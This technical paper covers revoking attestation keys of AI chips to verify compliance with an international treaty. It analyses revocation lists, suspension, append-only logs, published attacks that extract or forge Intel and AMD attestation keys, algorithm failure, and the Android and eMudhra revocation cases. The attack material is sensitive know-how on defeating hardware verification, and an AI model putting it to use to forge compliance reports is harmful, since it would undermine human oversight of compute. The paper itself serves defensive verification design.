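| Allowlist | About 24 hours | Can use its last copy, but rejects new chips | Who downloads the list, but not which chips they check |

A status check can show the company running the service which chips an inspector is examining and when. Under the terms of its free research and development service, NVIDIA (2025) collects the user's IP address and certificates that uniquely identify the chip. It also announced that from 15 August 2025 it would require a key linked to a user account and slow down requests without one. If State B used such a service to inspect State A's chips, State B might fear that the company or its home government would warn State A.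 Downloading the entire revocation list avoids this problem.

A treaty also needs a rule for revocation checks that cannot be completed. NVIDIA's verifier aborts if the network stays down, according to its general troubleshooting guide. NVIDIA's remote service has separate error codes for a revoked certificate, an unknown certificate and a failed query, so treaty parties could treat these cases differently. A cheating state could block the connection if parties accepted reports after a failed query, but counting every failure against the state could make an honest one look like a violator when a cable is cut. Faking a failure is also easy because, as Santesson and colleagues point out, the revocation-status service does not sign its error messages. They suggest that verifiers who cannot reach the service fall back on a revocation list.

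A verifier run on one's own premises can still depend on NVIDIA. Intel's verification service, for example, can use a local verifier for NVIDIA chips, but that verifier gets certificate statuses and firmware reference values from NVIDIA.

For sites with no outside connection, NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, a system that stores status answers and reference values on the customer's premises. Local verifiers can query this store without telling NVIDIA about each check. But a stored answer cannot contain a random number that the verifier picks later, so the verifier cannot use one to detect a replayed answer. If answers last 24 hours, someone has to bring in new ones every day. If the state under inspection runs the store, it can delay news of a revocation, but only until the old answers expire. Access to Trust Outpost requires an agreement with NVIDIA, which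 a rival government might be unable or unwilling to get.

### Suspension

Suspension lets an operator act before an investigation is complete. The issuer lists the certificate with the reason "certificate hold". If investigators clear the chip, the issuer lifts the hold, and if they find that someone stole the key, the issuer changes the reason to "key compromise". A status service returns "revoked" for both suspended and permanently revoked certificates, so verifiers have to read the reason to tell them apart.

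NVIDIA publishes a file of reference values for each firmware and driver version, and its *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* mentions a hold as one possible status of such a file. The company's verifier can accept a file on hold, and the result has a field for a warning. Users must turn this option on, and it is off by default according to a package listing by Socket, a software security company. The option is only a partial model for a treaty because it covers reference files, not the chips' own certificates. Users can keep running suspect firmware with a warning, but NVIDIA does not describe a similar option for a suspect chip.

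A suspended chip can still sign, so verifiers could keep sending it random numbers and storing its reports without judging them. If investigators cleared the chip, the stored reports would count as evidence, and the wrongful suspension would have caused a delay but no gap in the owner's record. If they confirmed that its key was stolen, the verifiers would discard the reports.

A suspension can also affect reports from before it began. In a sample list in Red Hat's *CRL Extensions*, the issuer put a certificate on hold on 29 July 2009 but gave 27 July as its invalidity date. Once an issuer lifts a hold, later full lists omit it, so anyone checking whether a chip was under suspicion on a given day needs an archive of old lists.

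### Blocking a certificate or a public key

An entry on a standard revocation list identifies a certificate, not the key inside it, and one key can have several certificates. For example, a chip's manufacturer and a treaty body might each issue a certificate for the same key. If only the manufacturer revoked its certificate, someone who stole the key could keep using the treaty body's. Verifiers can prevent this by blocking the public key, so that they reject every certificate for it. Some browser makers' block lists can block keys this way.

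Blocking a chip's public key is the right response when its private key has leaked, but it goes too far if the thief took only a factory's signing key. New certificates would contain the same blocked public keys, so the manufacturer could not use them to bring the chips back into service.

Another reason to block keys is that the H100 signs the certificate for its own attestation key and does not publish revocation lists. If a thief has only the attestation key for one firmware version, verifiers could block the matching public key and accept the chip again once a firmware update gives it a new key. Revoking the device identity certificate would exclude the chip under every firmware version.

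### Which past reports still count

Suppose someone extracts the key of a chip in State A on 1 March, and the operator revokes it on 1 June. The chip reports to State B every week, so State B receives 13 reports between the two dates. Each has a valid signature, but the signature no longer shows whether the report came from the chip or a forger.

How a revocation affects past reports depends on whether the parties have an independent record of when each report arrived. State B could create such a record by sending a fingerprint of every report, on arrival, to a body that all three states trust. The body would add the time and sign the result. This assumes that the body's clock is right.

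| When the report was supposedly made | With an independent record of arrival | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1 March | Counts if the record shows that it arrived before 1 March | Doubtful, because a forger could have made it later |
| 1 March to 1 June | Does not count by itself | Does not count by itself |
| After 1 June | Verifiers reject it | Verifiers reject it |

State B can still judge the older reports for itself. It chose the random number in each one and knows when the reply arrived, so it can be confident that a report from February was made in February. It cannot prove this to State C, because State B could be lying about its records. If State A and State B were allies, they could use the stolen key in July to create a report "from February" with a suitable random number. Without an independent record, State C would have reason to doubt every report the chip has made.

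Losing the 13 reports does not prove that State A cheated. The chip may have signed all of them itself, and the thief may never have used the key. State A could offer other evidence for those three months, such as power records or an inspection, but it no longer has the signed proof. If the key belonged to a batch of 100,000 chips that all reported weekly, 1.3 million reports would be in doubt.

The parties could instead accept every report that arrived before the revocation on 1 June. This would protect honest owners, but it would also let a cheat's three months of forged reports stand and give State A a reason to delay the revocation. The extraction date is the safer cutoff for reports used to verify a treaty.

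Investigators may not know that date, however, because they might find a forged report or a copied key without learning when the key was stolen. A cautious rule would set the invalidity date at the last time someone independent confirmed that the chip was intact. If inspectors had last found its seals unbroken on 15 January, reports that arrived after that day could no longer be trusted. This works for physical attacks, but a software attack leaves the seals unbroken. If a software flaw lets attackers extract keys from any chip of a model, the cautious date could be the day the first chip of that model was sold.

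An independent record also prevents a state from disowning its own reports. Suppose a genuine report from February shows that State A broke the treaty. State A could leak the chip's key in March and claim that someone had forged the report. If the report's fingerprint was on record in February, State A would have to show that the key was stolen before then. The parties should therefore not accept an owner's word for the date of a theft.

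RFC 5280 keeps the date of revocation separate from the date of compromise. The rules that browser makers and certificate issuers have agreed for web certificates make an exception. Under their section *CRL and CRL entry extensions*, an issuer that learns of an earlier compromise should backdate the revocation, because some software treats the revocation date as the start of the compromise. A treaty would do better to keep both dates. In the example, an entry with only the March date would not show that verifiers had accepted the key until June.

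Old reports may also outlast the certificates needed to check them. RFC 5280 lets software check a certificate as of a past date, but only a date within the certificate's validity period. An issuer may drop expired certificates from its revocation lists. Santesson and colleagues describe status services that keep records after certificates expire and state how far back those records go, with seven years as an example. Weekly certificates would make archives essential, since almost every certificate in a dispute would already have expired.

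### A log that every state can check

An operator could show different revocation lists to different states. It might send State B a list that includes 1,000 of State A's chips, and send State A's ally, State C, a list that omits them, both with valid signatures. Under RFC 5280, lists issued at different times must have different numbers, so two conflicting lists with the same number would be evidence of misconduct, but the states would find the conflict only by comparing their lists. Status checks make the deception harder to notice because each verifier receives separate answers about individual chips.

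A public append-only log makes such deception detectable. The operator adds the fingerprint of every new list to the log, and verifiers reject any list whose fingerprint is missing. The log works as follows:

1. The operator computes a fingerprint of each entry, combines the fingerprints in pairs, fingerprints each pair, and repeats this until a single summary fingerprint remains. Changing any entry would change the summary.
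2. The operator signs the summary and the number of entries it covers.
3. When a verifier receives a revocation list, it also receives the few intermediate fingerprints needed to recompute the summary from that list's entry. In a log of one million entries, about 20 are enough, or 640 bytes.
4. When the log grows, the operator supplies a similar short proof that the new log contains all of the old one unchanged, with additions only at the end.
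5. The states exchange the signed summaries through a channel that the operator does not control, such as their embassies.

If the operator puts both conflicting lists in the same log, everyone who reads it can see them. If it keeps two separate logs, their summaries differ, and once State B and State C compare summaries for the same number of entries, they have two contradictory statements signed by the operator that they can show to anyone. The log does not prevent the deception before that comparison, and it offers no protection if the states never make it.

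An operator could publish the same list to everyone and still give one verifier a false status answer, so status answers need an extra rule. Each answer could include the number of the list it is based on, which the status-check standard already allows. The verifier could then look up the chip in that list and prove any contradiction between the list and the signed answer.

The same kind of log could record when compliance reports arrive. Verifiers would submit only fingerprints of the reports, so the log would not reveal what the chips had computed. If the states exchanged a summary of the log on 28 February, nobody could later insert a forged February report without changing that summary. The states could then show that a logged report existed by that date, even if they did not trust the operator's clock.

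## Key extractions shown in laboratories, and what revocation could repair

A revocation list can contain only keys that someone knows or suspects are compromised. From October 2025 to September 2026, security researchers published attacks that undermined the attestation of Intel and AMD processors, in some cases by extracting secret keys. These controlled experiments on a few machines show what an attacker who owns the hardware can get and roughly what an attack costs, but not how often such attacks happen outside a laboratory.

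Most of the attacks target confidential computing modes, which hide a customer's data even from the company running the server. Intel's versions are SGX and the newer TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. AI servers use Intel or AMD processors as hosts for their AI chips, so a flaw in the host can also cast doubt on what the AI chips report.

### Keys taken from Intel and AMD processors

TEE.fail, published in October 2025, is a physical attack on the memory of a running server. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built the equipment for under $1,000 from parts that hobbyists can buy second-hand. Earlier work had put a comparable setup at about $170,000. On Intel server processors, they extracted the Provisioning Certification Key, which certifies the attestation keys that sign a processor's reports. A thief with this key can create new attestation keys and sign any report in the processor's name. The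 machine they attacked was fully updated and had the attestation status "UpToDate", which verifiers treat as fully trusted.

On AMD's Zen 5 processors, the team extracted only signing keys that belonged to software running in the protected mode, not the processor's own attestation key. The Hacker News (2025) quoted the researchers as saying that the keys they took from Intel and AMD systems included "in some cases secret attestation keys", but those cases were all on Intel systems. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, notes that SGX and TDX hold their attestation keys in main memory, where such an attack can reach them. A chip designed for a treaty should therefore never let its attestation key leave the chip's package.

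*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes the software attack on AMD's Milan generation, which exposes the seed of a processor's attestation keys. Shen and Qin tested it on EPYC 7413 server processors. They gained initial access through a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021. An owner could copy the seed and then install AMD's patch, and the processor would correctly report that its firmware was up to date.

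In March 2026 the researcher Ermolov extracted the "global wrapping key" for SGX from Gemini Lake, a line of low-cost Intel processors for small computers. A wrapping key encrypts other keys for storage. If many chips share this key, as its name suggests, extracting it from one chip removes a layer of protection from the secrets on all of them. The key is fixed in hardware fuses, so Intel cannot replace it with an update.

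### False reports without a stolen key

An attacker can sometimes forge a report without extracting a key. DDRop, published in September 2026, is a physical attack that interferes with a server's memory. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) lists parts costing $159 per device, excluding research and assembly. The attack affects Intel and AMD servers, but the researchers forged attestations only on Intel TDX. In that forgery, a genuine processor signed a false measurement with its genuine key, so a machine running a backdoored program passed as one running approved software. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the researchers describe DDRop as the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system.

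*Mior* (2026), also published that month, describes a software-only attack that forges valid reports on AMD servers.

Unlike someone with an extracted key, someone using an attack like DDRop has to keep a genuine server running and get it to sign. Location checks based on how quickly a chip replies could therefore still work, even if its reports about its software were false. Revoking the server's key would also stop the false reports, but verifiers would first have to detect them.

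TEE.fail affected NVIDIA's attestation in another way, without extracting a key from an NVIDIA chip. Chuang and colleagues found that they could present an attestation from an NVIDIA chip in a different computer as if it came from their own. Together with the forged Intel reports, this let them pass NVIDIA's attestation while running AI workloads without protection. Including a fresh random number in each request would not necessarily prevent this, because the other computer could answer in real time.

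Verifiers would have to revoke the Intel key rather than the NVIDIA chip's key, because the NVIDIA chip may not be compromised and the forger could use a report from another one. If each server in the example fleet holds eight AI chips, the fleet has 125,000 servers, and one compromised host processor casts doubt on the reports of eight chips. The owner could recover by replacing the host processor and keeping the AI chips, provided the replacement did not have the same flaw.

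### What the vendors did

Neither Intel nor AMD treated TEE.fail as a defect it had to repair. Intel listed fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 processors as affected in its security notice, *TEE.fail* (2025), but said it still considered such physical attacks out of scope. AMD took the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and said it did not plan to provide mitigations. Neither company announced a revocation in its notice.

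Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that it could not fix the underlying weakness in current processors with an update to their microcode, the lowest level of a processor's software. A fix requires new hardware. As of 2026, Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for one. De Meulemeester and colleagues informed Intel and AMD about DDRop before publishing it.

Like NVIDIA's exclusion of physical attacks, this position suits cloud customers but not a treaty, because the suspected party houses the chips. De Meulemeester and colleagues list government-compelled physical access as one way an attacker could install their device.

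AMD has nevertheless begun to address some physical attacks, according to *AMD SEV-SNP*. Its current firmware checks memory for one kind of tampering at start-up, and the attestation report records whether the check was completed. The newest report format also lists which mitigations were active when the protected machine started and when the processor made the report. A verifier could therefore refuse processors that lack a particular mitigation without revoking anything. This works only while the attestation key is safe, since anyone who has extracted it can forge these fields.

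### Why revoking single keys is not enough

Revoking a stolen key stops a forger from impersonating one chip, but if the flaw remains, the same equipment can extract a key from another. A firmware update gives an Intel processor a new key, as with AMD's versioned keys, but the attacker can extract that one too. Verifiers also cannot block the attack by requiring newer firmware, because the machine in the TEE.fail experiment was already fully updated.

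Suppose State A forges reports using keys extracted from 1,000 of its 500,000 chips, and inspectors identify all 1,000 chips. Revoking those keys would stop only 0.2% of State A's chips from attesting. The flaw would still let State A extract keys from another 1,000 chips, and it could do this 499 more times. Each time, inspectors would need new evidence about particular chips.

Discovery would still hurt State A politically, but cheap equipment makes blame harder to assign. A government laboratory is a natural suspect when an attack costs $170,000 and takes specialist skill, but State A could plausibly blame a technician or a criminal for an attack that costs under $1,000.

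| Attack | What the attacker gains | What revoking one key achieves | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | An Intel processor's certification key | Ends forgery in that processor's name | The same flaw in other affected processors |
| DDRop | False reports signed by a genuine Intel processor | Makes verifiers reject that processor's reports | The device can be moved to another server |
| Milan seed extraction | The seed of an AMD processor's attestation keys | Blocks the key for one firmware version | The thief can derive keys for other versions |
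| Wrapping key extraction | A key that protects other stored keys | Nothing directly, since the wrapping key does not sign reports | The lost layer of protection |

Verifiers cannot tell which Milan processors have had their seeds extracted, so they cannot close the gap by revoking individual processors. They could close it immediately by withdrawing trust from the whole model, but if the example fleet consisted of a single model, an experiment on a handful of chips would leave all one million unattestable. Alternatively, they could keep accepting the model but require evidence besides the chip's signature, such as an inspection or proof of where the chip has been.

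### Accepting only chips in known buildings

Operators of confidential computing have mostly chosen to seek additional evidence about processors. Chuang and colleagues report that, after they disclosed TEE.fail, operators moved towards checking that a processor was in a secure data centre. A stricter option is an allowlist of individual processors in buildings where attackers cannot reach them. Several blockchain projects that rely on confidential computing are implementing one or both measures.

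Proof of Cloud, an alliance of independent organisations, keeps a shared register that links each processor's permanent identifier to a physical location. Sakurai describes the register as signed and append-only. Registering a machine can involve an in-person check by members, radio tags that reveal tampering, and cryptographic evidence. Each addition needs a majority vote. The process is expensive, but it is the closest of these schemes to what a treaty would need, because the alliance designed it for participants who distrust one another.

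Sakurai's own design, TEE Anchor, is cheaper because it needs no shared register or vote. The organisation that houses a processor vouches for it as follows:

1. The organisation reads the processor's permanent identifier from data that the manufacturer has signed.
2. It signs a certificate containing that identifier, with a certificate chain leading to its own root key.
3. A verifier checks the processor's attestation in the usual way.
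4. The verifier then checks the organisation's certificate and confirms that both contain the same identifier.

The certificate includes the processor's identifier because attestation keys change with every firmware update. If someone steals a key from a processor outside the organisation's buildings, reports forged with it will carry that processor's identifier and fail the last step. In tests, the extra verification took about five milliseconds.

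The organisation can also revoke its certificate without waiting for the manufacturer. Sakurai gives this as a reason for the design, because the manufacturer can revoke a compromised machine only after someone reports it, and may then take time to do so. SGX.Fail, a 2022 study, found vulnerable Intel machines still rated as trusted months after researchers disclosed the flaws.

Intel has proposed a similar scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsements, as a countermeasure to physical attacks. A machine's owner signs a certificate containing the machine's identifier. AMD's VLEK can serve a similar purpose, because its certificate ties a report to a particular cloud provider. Each scheme covers only its maker's processors, whereas TEE Anchor supports Intel, AMD and Arm designs. Sakurai did not test TEE Anchor on AI accelerators, but the same method should work in principle for the H100, because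 it has its own device identity certificate.

A treaty would have to change who endorses the chips, because TEE Anchor assumes that the organisation housing the machine is honest and keeps attackers out. State A's signature on its own chips would add nothing to its promise to comply, so an inspectorate would have to sign instead. The inspectorate would need seals, cameras or staff in the building to know that nobody had tampered with the chips.

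Suppose State A keeps 400,000 chips of one model in buildings that inspectors have monitored since delivery, and 100,000 elsewhere. If researchers then publish a physical attack on that model, verifiers could reject the 100,000 and keep accepting the rest. State A would retain 80% of its attestable stock instead of none.

The date monitoring began matters because a key copied before then would still work. If State A had a chip for a year before moving it into a monitored building, it could have copied the key in that time. Sakurai suggests that organisations reset a machine's attestation secrets when they install it, where the hardware allows this. Chips with secrets fixed in fuses would have to go straight from the factory into monitored buildings.

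Monitoring a building also does little against software attacks. The Milan extraction and Mior require control of the server's software, which State A's administrators could have without opening the machine. Inspectors would have to restrict what software the administrators can install, or withdraw the affected model as before.

### What the experiments imply for AI chips

None of the experiments above extracted a key from an AI accelerator. In TEE.fail, the stolen keys were Intel's and the NVIDIA attestation was genuine. The physical attacks used the removable memory of ordinary servers, whereas the H100's main memory is inside the chip package, so the same equipment would not work on it directly. The H100's keys could still be vulnerable, because the Milan attack shows that firmware flaws can expose secrets fused into a processor, and AI chips also have firmware and fused secrets. Before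 a treaty relied on a particular accelerator, its parties would have to check whether anyone had already extracted a key from it and commission their own attempts.

Published attacks are also a poor guide to how many keys attackers have taken. Academic researchers usually warn the vendor and then publish, but a state that extracted keys to cheat would keep quiet, and its forged reports would pass every check. The published cases therefore show only the minimum of what is possible. Success rates cannot be calculated from them either, because researchers seldom publish failed attempts.

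A state could also spend far more than $1,000 on an attack, but the researchers attacked commercial hardware whose makers had excluded physical attacks from their threat models. A chip built for a treaty, with a tamper-resistant enclosure, might resist much better. The experiments are strong evidence against relying on today's server processors in a rival's hands, but weaker evidence about treaty hardware, which nobody has built yet.

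### Failure of the signature algorithm

Each of these attacks starts with a machine the attacker controls. A mathematical break in the signature algorithm would not require such a machine, since the attacker could work from the public key in a chip's certificate. NVIDIA's published certificates use ECDSA, and AMD's processors sign their attestation reports with it.

This possibility became less remote on 5 December 2026, when the AI developers Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that tests of their unreleased AI models had exposed weaknesses in some widely used internet cryptography. Each company made its discovery independently. The weaknesses are mathematical and were there from the start. The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards, which NIST, the US standards agency, issued to protect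 against quantum computers. They informed the US government and plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

The companies did not name the algorithms, describe their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. The public therefore does not know whether ECDSA is affected or how much computing power an attack would take. The recommended remedy suggests that the algorithms are public-key ones, since the post-quantum standards replace those, but public-key cryptography includes encryption and key exchange as well as signatures. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) interprets the statement as a strong sign that no cryptographic catastrophe is imminent. The statement gives treaty designers a reason to prepare for an algorithm failure, but it is not evidence that one has affected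 attestation keys.

If ECDSA did fail, revoking individual keys would not help, because a forger could sign as any chip. Neither separate keys for each chip nor national batches would limit the damage, and an allowlist of public keys would not keep forgers out. Monitored buildings would keep intruders away from the chips but could not stop someone elsewhere from forging the chips' signatures. State B could even frame State C by forging a report from one of State C's chips, so a signed report would no longer prove either compliance or a violation.

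All three states' attestations would become useless, but perhaps not at the same time. A government that learned of the weakness first could forge reports while its rivals still trusted them. The December discoveries were kept secret for good reasons, but that secrecy shows how one government could learn of a weakness before the others.

The parties would also struggle to decide which past reports still counted. They can look for the date a key was stolen, but a mathematical weakness has no such date, and someone else may have found it before the publicly known discovery. A log of report fingerprints would still help if the weakness did not affect the fingerprints, but the parties would have to agree on the earliest day anyone could plausibly have forged a report.

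Some existing chips might be able to switch signature algorithms. AMD's key derivation is one-way, so an attacker who computed a chip's attestation key from its public key would not learn the chip's fused secret. New firmware could, in principle, derive a key for another algorithm from that secret. The chip could not prove that the new key was its own by signing it with the old one, because an attacker could forge that signature. But Sakurai notes that the manufacturer knows either the attestation key or the secret behind it. Although storing these secrets makes a manufacturer an attractive target, one that had kept them could calculate each chip's new public key and certify it.

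This would work only if the chip did not use the broken algorithm to check its own firmware. Otherwise, an attacker could sign malicious firmware and use it to read out the secret. Rival states would also have to trust the manufacturer's records. Future hardware may avoid part of the problem. Intel plans to add post-quantum cryptography to its confidential computing technology, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*.

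New algorithms can fail as well. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic researchers used an AI model to significantly weaken HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. No production system was affected. A treaty could guard against such failures by requiring chips to sign every report twice, using algorithms based on different mathematics. A forger would then have to break both, and if one failed, verifiers could rely on the other while the parties replaced the broken one. The chips would need both keys, and certificates for them, before either algorithm failed.

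## Mass revocations in commercial systems

When a key leaks from a product already in use, someone has to decide how quickly to revoke it and what to do for the honest owners who depend on it. Google makes that decision for Android phones. In October 2026, browser makers made it for eight keys belonging to eMudhra, an Indian company that issued website certificates. Cases like these provide dates and decisions that design documents and laboratory experiments cannot. But most of the accounts come from the companies involved, and they cover only compromises that somebody found and disclosed.

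### Android's shared keys

An Android phone can attest to the software it booted and confirm that an app's key is in secure hardware. *Trust but verify attestation with revocation* (Barnes and Willden, 2019) explains that, from Android 8.0, manufacturers had to install a batch key from Google in every phone they made. Each batch had to be large enough that nobody could use the key to identify a phone. The Android Open Source Project's *9.11. Keys and Credentials* states that manufacturers could meet this requirement by giving all phones of a model variant the same key unless they made at least 100,000 of them. A less popular model could therefore have a single key, and one leak would compromise every phone of that model.

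These keys could leak without anyone attacking a phone, because Google supplied them as secrets that each manufacturer had to protect in its factories. Barnes and Willden list accidental disclosure and mishandling as reasons for revocation, along with suspected extraction by an attacker.

In 2019 Google replaced its standard revocation lists and status checks, which it had found too inflexible, with a single public list at a fixed web address. The list contains only keys with a problem and marks each as revoked or suspended. Android Developers' *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* gives two sample entries, one for a key revoked because it was stored on an insecure system and one for a key suspended because of a software bug.

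An entry in the revocation list can include an expiry date, a reason and a short comment, but the format has no field for the date of the revocation or of the compromise. An app that only has to decide whether to accept a phone today doesn't need those dates, but treaty parties would need both to judge which past reports they can still trust. The list also doesn't show how many phones share a key, so outsiders cannot use it to count the honest owners affected.

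Google learns of leaked keys by analysing attestations from phones in use, by finding the keys on social media and other public sites, and from security researchers. Barnes and Willden wrote that affected keys "must be immediately revoked". Android Developers now publishes a more cautious policy, under which Google typically revokes a leaked key within several days of discovery but usually waits longer if it can securely give the affected phones new keys. Google also considers how many phones the revocation would affect.

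Delaying revocation lets honest owners keep using their phones normally, but it also gives forgers more time to use the compromised keys. Google can make this trade-off alone because it issues the keys and runs the revocation list. It also has little reason to suspect the owners, most of whom don't know their phone contains such a key.

### What a revocation means for phone owners

A phone with a revoked key still makes calls and runs apps, but services that check attestations may reject it. *Upgrading Android Attestation* (Bires, 2022) mentions digital identity documents, digital car keys and SafetyNet, Google's service for checking whether a phone has been modified. Because services increasingly rely on attestation, Bires writes, revocation "can have a large impact on the consumer whose device is affected". The owner may have done nothing wrong, since the key may have leaked in a factory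 before the phone was sold.

Not every owner can recover from a revocation. Google's policy allows for phones that can securely receive new keys, but Android Developers notes that older phones with factory keys do not support key rotation, so a revocation may last for the life of those phones. Google's accounts describe this harm in general terms and do not follow any particular group of owners. They show that Google considered the problem serious enough to redesign the system, but not how many people lost access or what they lost access to.

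### From factory keys to remote certificates

Bires describes the replacement, Remote Key Provisioning, which works as follows:

1. In the factory, each phone generates a permanent key pair. The manufacturer reads out only the public key and sends it to Google.
2. When the owner first connects the phone to the internet, it generates attestation keys and asks Google to certify them. It signs the request with its permanent private key.
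3. Google checks the signature against the factory record and sends back certificates, which are generally valid for up to two months.
4. The phone uses a different attestation key for each app, and asks for more certificates when the old ones expire or run out.

The factory no longer handles any secrets, and Google can revoke the keys of a single phone. Privacy no longer depends on sharing keys, because apps never see the permanent key. Google also splits its servers so that the one that identifies the phone does not see the attestation keys it is certifying. Owners have to trust Google to maintain that separation, as a state would have to trust a foreign company that certified its chips this way.

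The new system also makes recovery easier. If a phone's software has a flaw, Google can refuse to certify new keys until the owner installs a fix, and the phone can then attest again. Certificates that Google issued before it learned of the flaw would remain valid for up to two months unless Google also revoked them.

According to Android Developers, key leaks affect only the older system. This is convincing for leaks from factories, since they never hold the private keys under the newer system. It is less convincing for extraction from the device, since the laboratory attacks on server processors showed that this is possible on other hardware. As with any remote replacement of keys, someone who had extracted a phone's permanent private key could collect new certificates in the phone's name until Google noticed.

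The transition has been slow. Bires announced the system as optional in Android 12 and required in Android 13, but according to Android Developers it was still optional in Android 15, and only phones that launch with Android 16 have to use it exclusively. Google's *High Assurance Digital Credentials on Android* (2026) describes secure hardware that signs with a key unique to the device, but still mentions sharing a key across a large batch as one way to protect privacy. Phones with factory keys will stay in use for years, so Google has to keep its revocation list for them.

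Google also replaced its root key for attestation in 2026, without any reported compromise. It told app developers to add the new root certificate by January. Phones that receive their certificates remotely began receiving certificate chains under the new root in February, and were due to use it exclusively by 10 April. Older phones stay on the old root, so verifiers have to trust both. If someone stole the old root's private key, Google could not move the older phones to the new root, and verifiers would have to either accept forgeries or reject all of those phones.

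### Eight keys that anyone could calculate

eMudhra used the brand name emSign for its certificates and sold them through Indian, American and Dutch companies. Eight of its intermediate keys turned out to be compromised. Six signed certificates for websites, and two signed certificates for software publishers. With one of the six, an attacker could issue a certificate for any website and impersonate it to a visitor whose connection the attacker controlled.

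A researcher reported the problem on 17 October 2026. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, credited the researcher only as Wayne. As proof, Wayne used all eight private keys in turn to sign a short text, "We have a problem here - Wayne". Dennis Jackson, a cryptography engineer at Mozilla, published the signatures on the website *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026) so that anyone could check them against the public keys in eMudhra's certificates.

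The same method could work under a treaty. An informant could prove that a chip's key had leaked by signing a message with it, without handing over the key or explaining how they got it. But the signature would not identify the thief, and a state that wanted to disown its chip's past reports could anonymously submit the same proof.

*Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds* (Helme, 2026) showed that all eight private keys were tiny numbers, so nobody had needed to steal them. Before this was known outside the company, The Hacker News' *Eight eMudhra CA Keys Compromised, Triggering Emergency Fixes Across Browsers and Software* (20 October 2026) listed as unknown how the keys had got out, when, and how many people had copies.

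Keys of this type consist of a secret number d and a public point on an elliptic curve, d × G, where G is a fixed public point. Calculating d from d × G is impractical if d is a random 384-bit number. eMudhra's values of d were all a single byte long. One was 4 and the largest was 237, so an attacker could calculate 1 × G, 2 × G, 3 × G and so on, and find the right one in at most 255 steps. Helme recovered all eight values on a laptop in less than a second. The certificates had passed every structural check, because a public key made from d = 4 is a valid point on the curve.

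eMudhra explained the cause in an incident report in November, which The Hacker News' *eMudhra Revokes 8 More CAs It Previously Declared Unaffected by Key Compromise* (2026) summarises. On 30 April 2025 the company generated 16 intermediate keys in hardware security modules, devices built to create and guard private keys. It wanted to move them to modules from a different vendor, so its staff wrote a script for the transfer and tried it out. The script read each key into an ordinary computer's memory and rebuilt it there. For eight keys, one faulty line kept only the first byte. The weak copy had almost the same label as the original, and staff sent the weak copy for certification.

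Two outside audits missed the mistake. eMudhra also had a warning in June 2025, when signatures on some of its revocation lists turned out to be invalid, but it fixed them by signing the lists again with the weak keys. This matters for treaty inspections of key generation because the hardware worked correctly, and an inspector who examined only the security modules or only the finished certificates would have found nothing wrong. Comparing the certified public key with the first one generated would have exposed the error, but eMudhra's procedure did not include that step.

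### Blocked within hours, trusted for weeks

The browser makers blocked the six website keys without waiting for eMudhra. Chrome's team verified the report and blocked the keys 100 minutes after receiving it. Mozilla received the report about two hours after Google did and took 2 hours 53 minutes to block them.

| When | Action |
|---|---|
| 17 October, 18:05 UTC | Google's Chrome team receives the report |
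| 17 October, 19:45 | Chrome blocks the six website keys |
| 17 October, 20:06 | Mozilla receives the report |
| 17 October, 22:59 | Mozilla completes its block in Firefox |
| 18 October | eMudhra revokes the eight intermediates |
| 19 October | Apple blocks them; makers of other software learn of the problem |
| 20 October | Microsoft blocks them; Mozilla and Google go public |
| 9 November | Apple fixes the command-line tools built into macOS |

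Both browsers regularly download a block list from their maker, so users did not have to update or restart anything. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) explains that Chrome blocked the public keys rather than individual certificates. This mattered because each key had two certificates, one from eMudhra and one from Sectigo, another issuer whose root many programs also trusted.

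Acting quickly also had little downside in this case. Chrome accepts a website certificate only if it appears in Certificate Transparency, a system of public certificate logs. Before the block, the logs contained no website certificate that depended on the six keys. Chrome's team could therefore be confident that blocking them would not take any site offline for its users, and that no forged certificate had worked in Chrome by default.

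The logs did not protect software that does not check them. Helme points out that most programs other than browsers, including common tools for downloading and installing software, do not check the logs or revocation status by default and rely on a list of trusted roots stored on the computer. Anyone could have calculated the keys during the previous 17 months, and there is no way to find out whether someone did. eMudhra's incident report mentions no known misuse, but this is weak evidence that none occurred, because so much of the vulnerable software keeps no record that would reveal it.

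In *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*, Jackson advised other software makers according to what their programs could do. Programs that reliably check revocation, and reject a certificate when they cannot complete the check, needed no change. Jackson told makers who could block individual intermediates to do so immediately. The rest had to consider removing the whole root, which also blocks legitimate certificates issued under it.

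Some companies were slow to block the keys in all their software. Safari was safe from 19 October, but Apple's command-line tools kept accepting the keys until users installed an update released 23 days after the first report. In *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident* (Greig, 2026), Brian Fox of the software security company Sonatype predicted that old releases and embedded devices would be among the last to stop trusting the keys. A program that ignores revocation could trust the revoked certificates until they expire in April 2040.

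### Withdrawing trust that customers relied on

Browser makers handled eMudhra's roots, which had honest users, more slowly than the eight weak keys, which had hardly any. On 20 October Mozilla removed the root above the weak keys from the list of trusted certificates that it shares with other software. Jackson warned that users of that software would lose access to some servers until the servers changed to new certificate chains. The block already protected Firefox's users, so the removal burdened honest servers to protect people whose software had no more precise way to block the weak keys.

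About 30,800 certificates held by customers in the United States belonged to the same generation, G3, as the weak keys. *The eMudhra incident report, macOS fixes and the deadline* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community, reports that eMudhra had moved these customers to a different root, G1, by 28 October. This replacement also failed when the company revoked eight more intermediates on 7 November, at least some of which it had been using to issue certificates since May.

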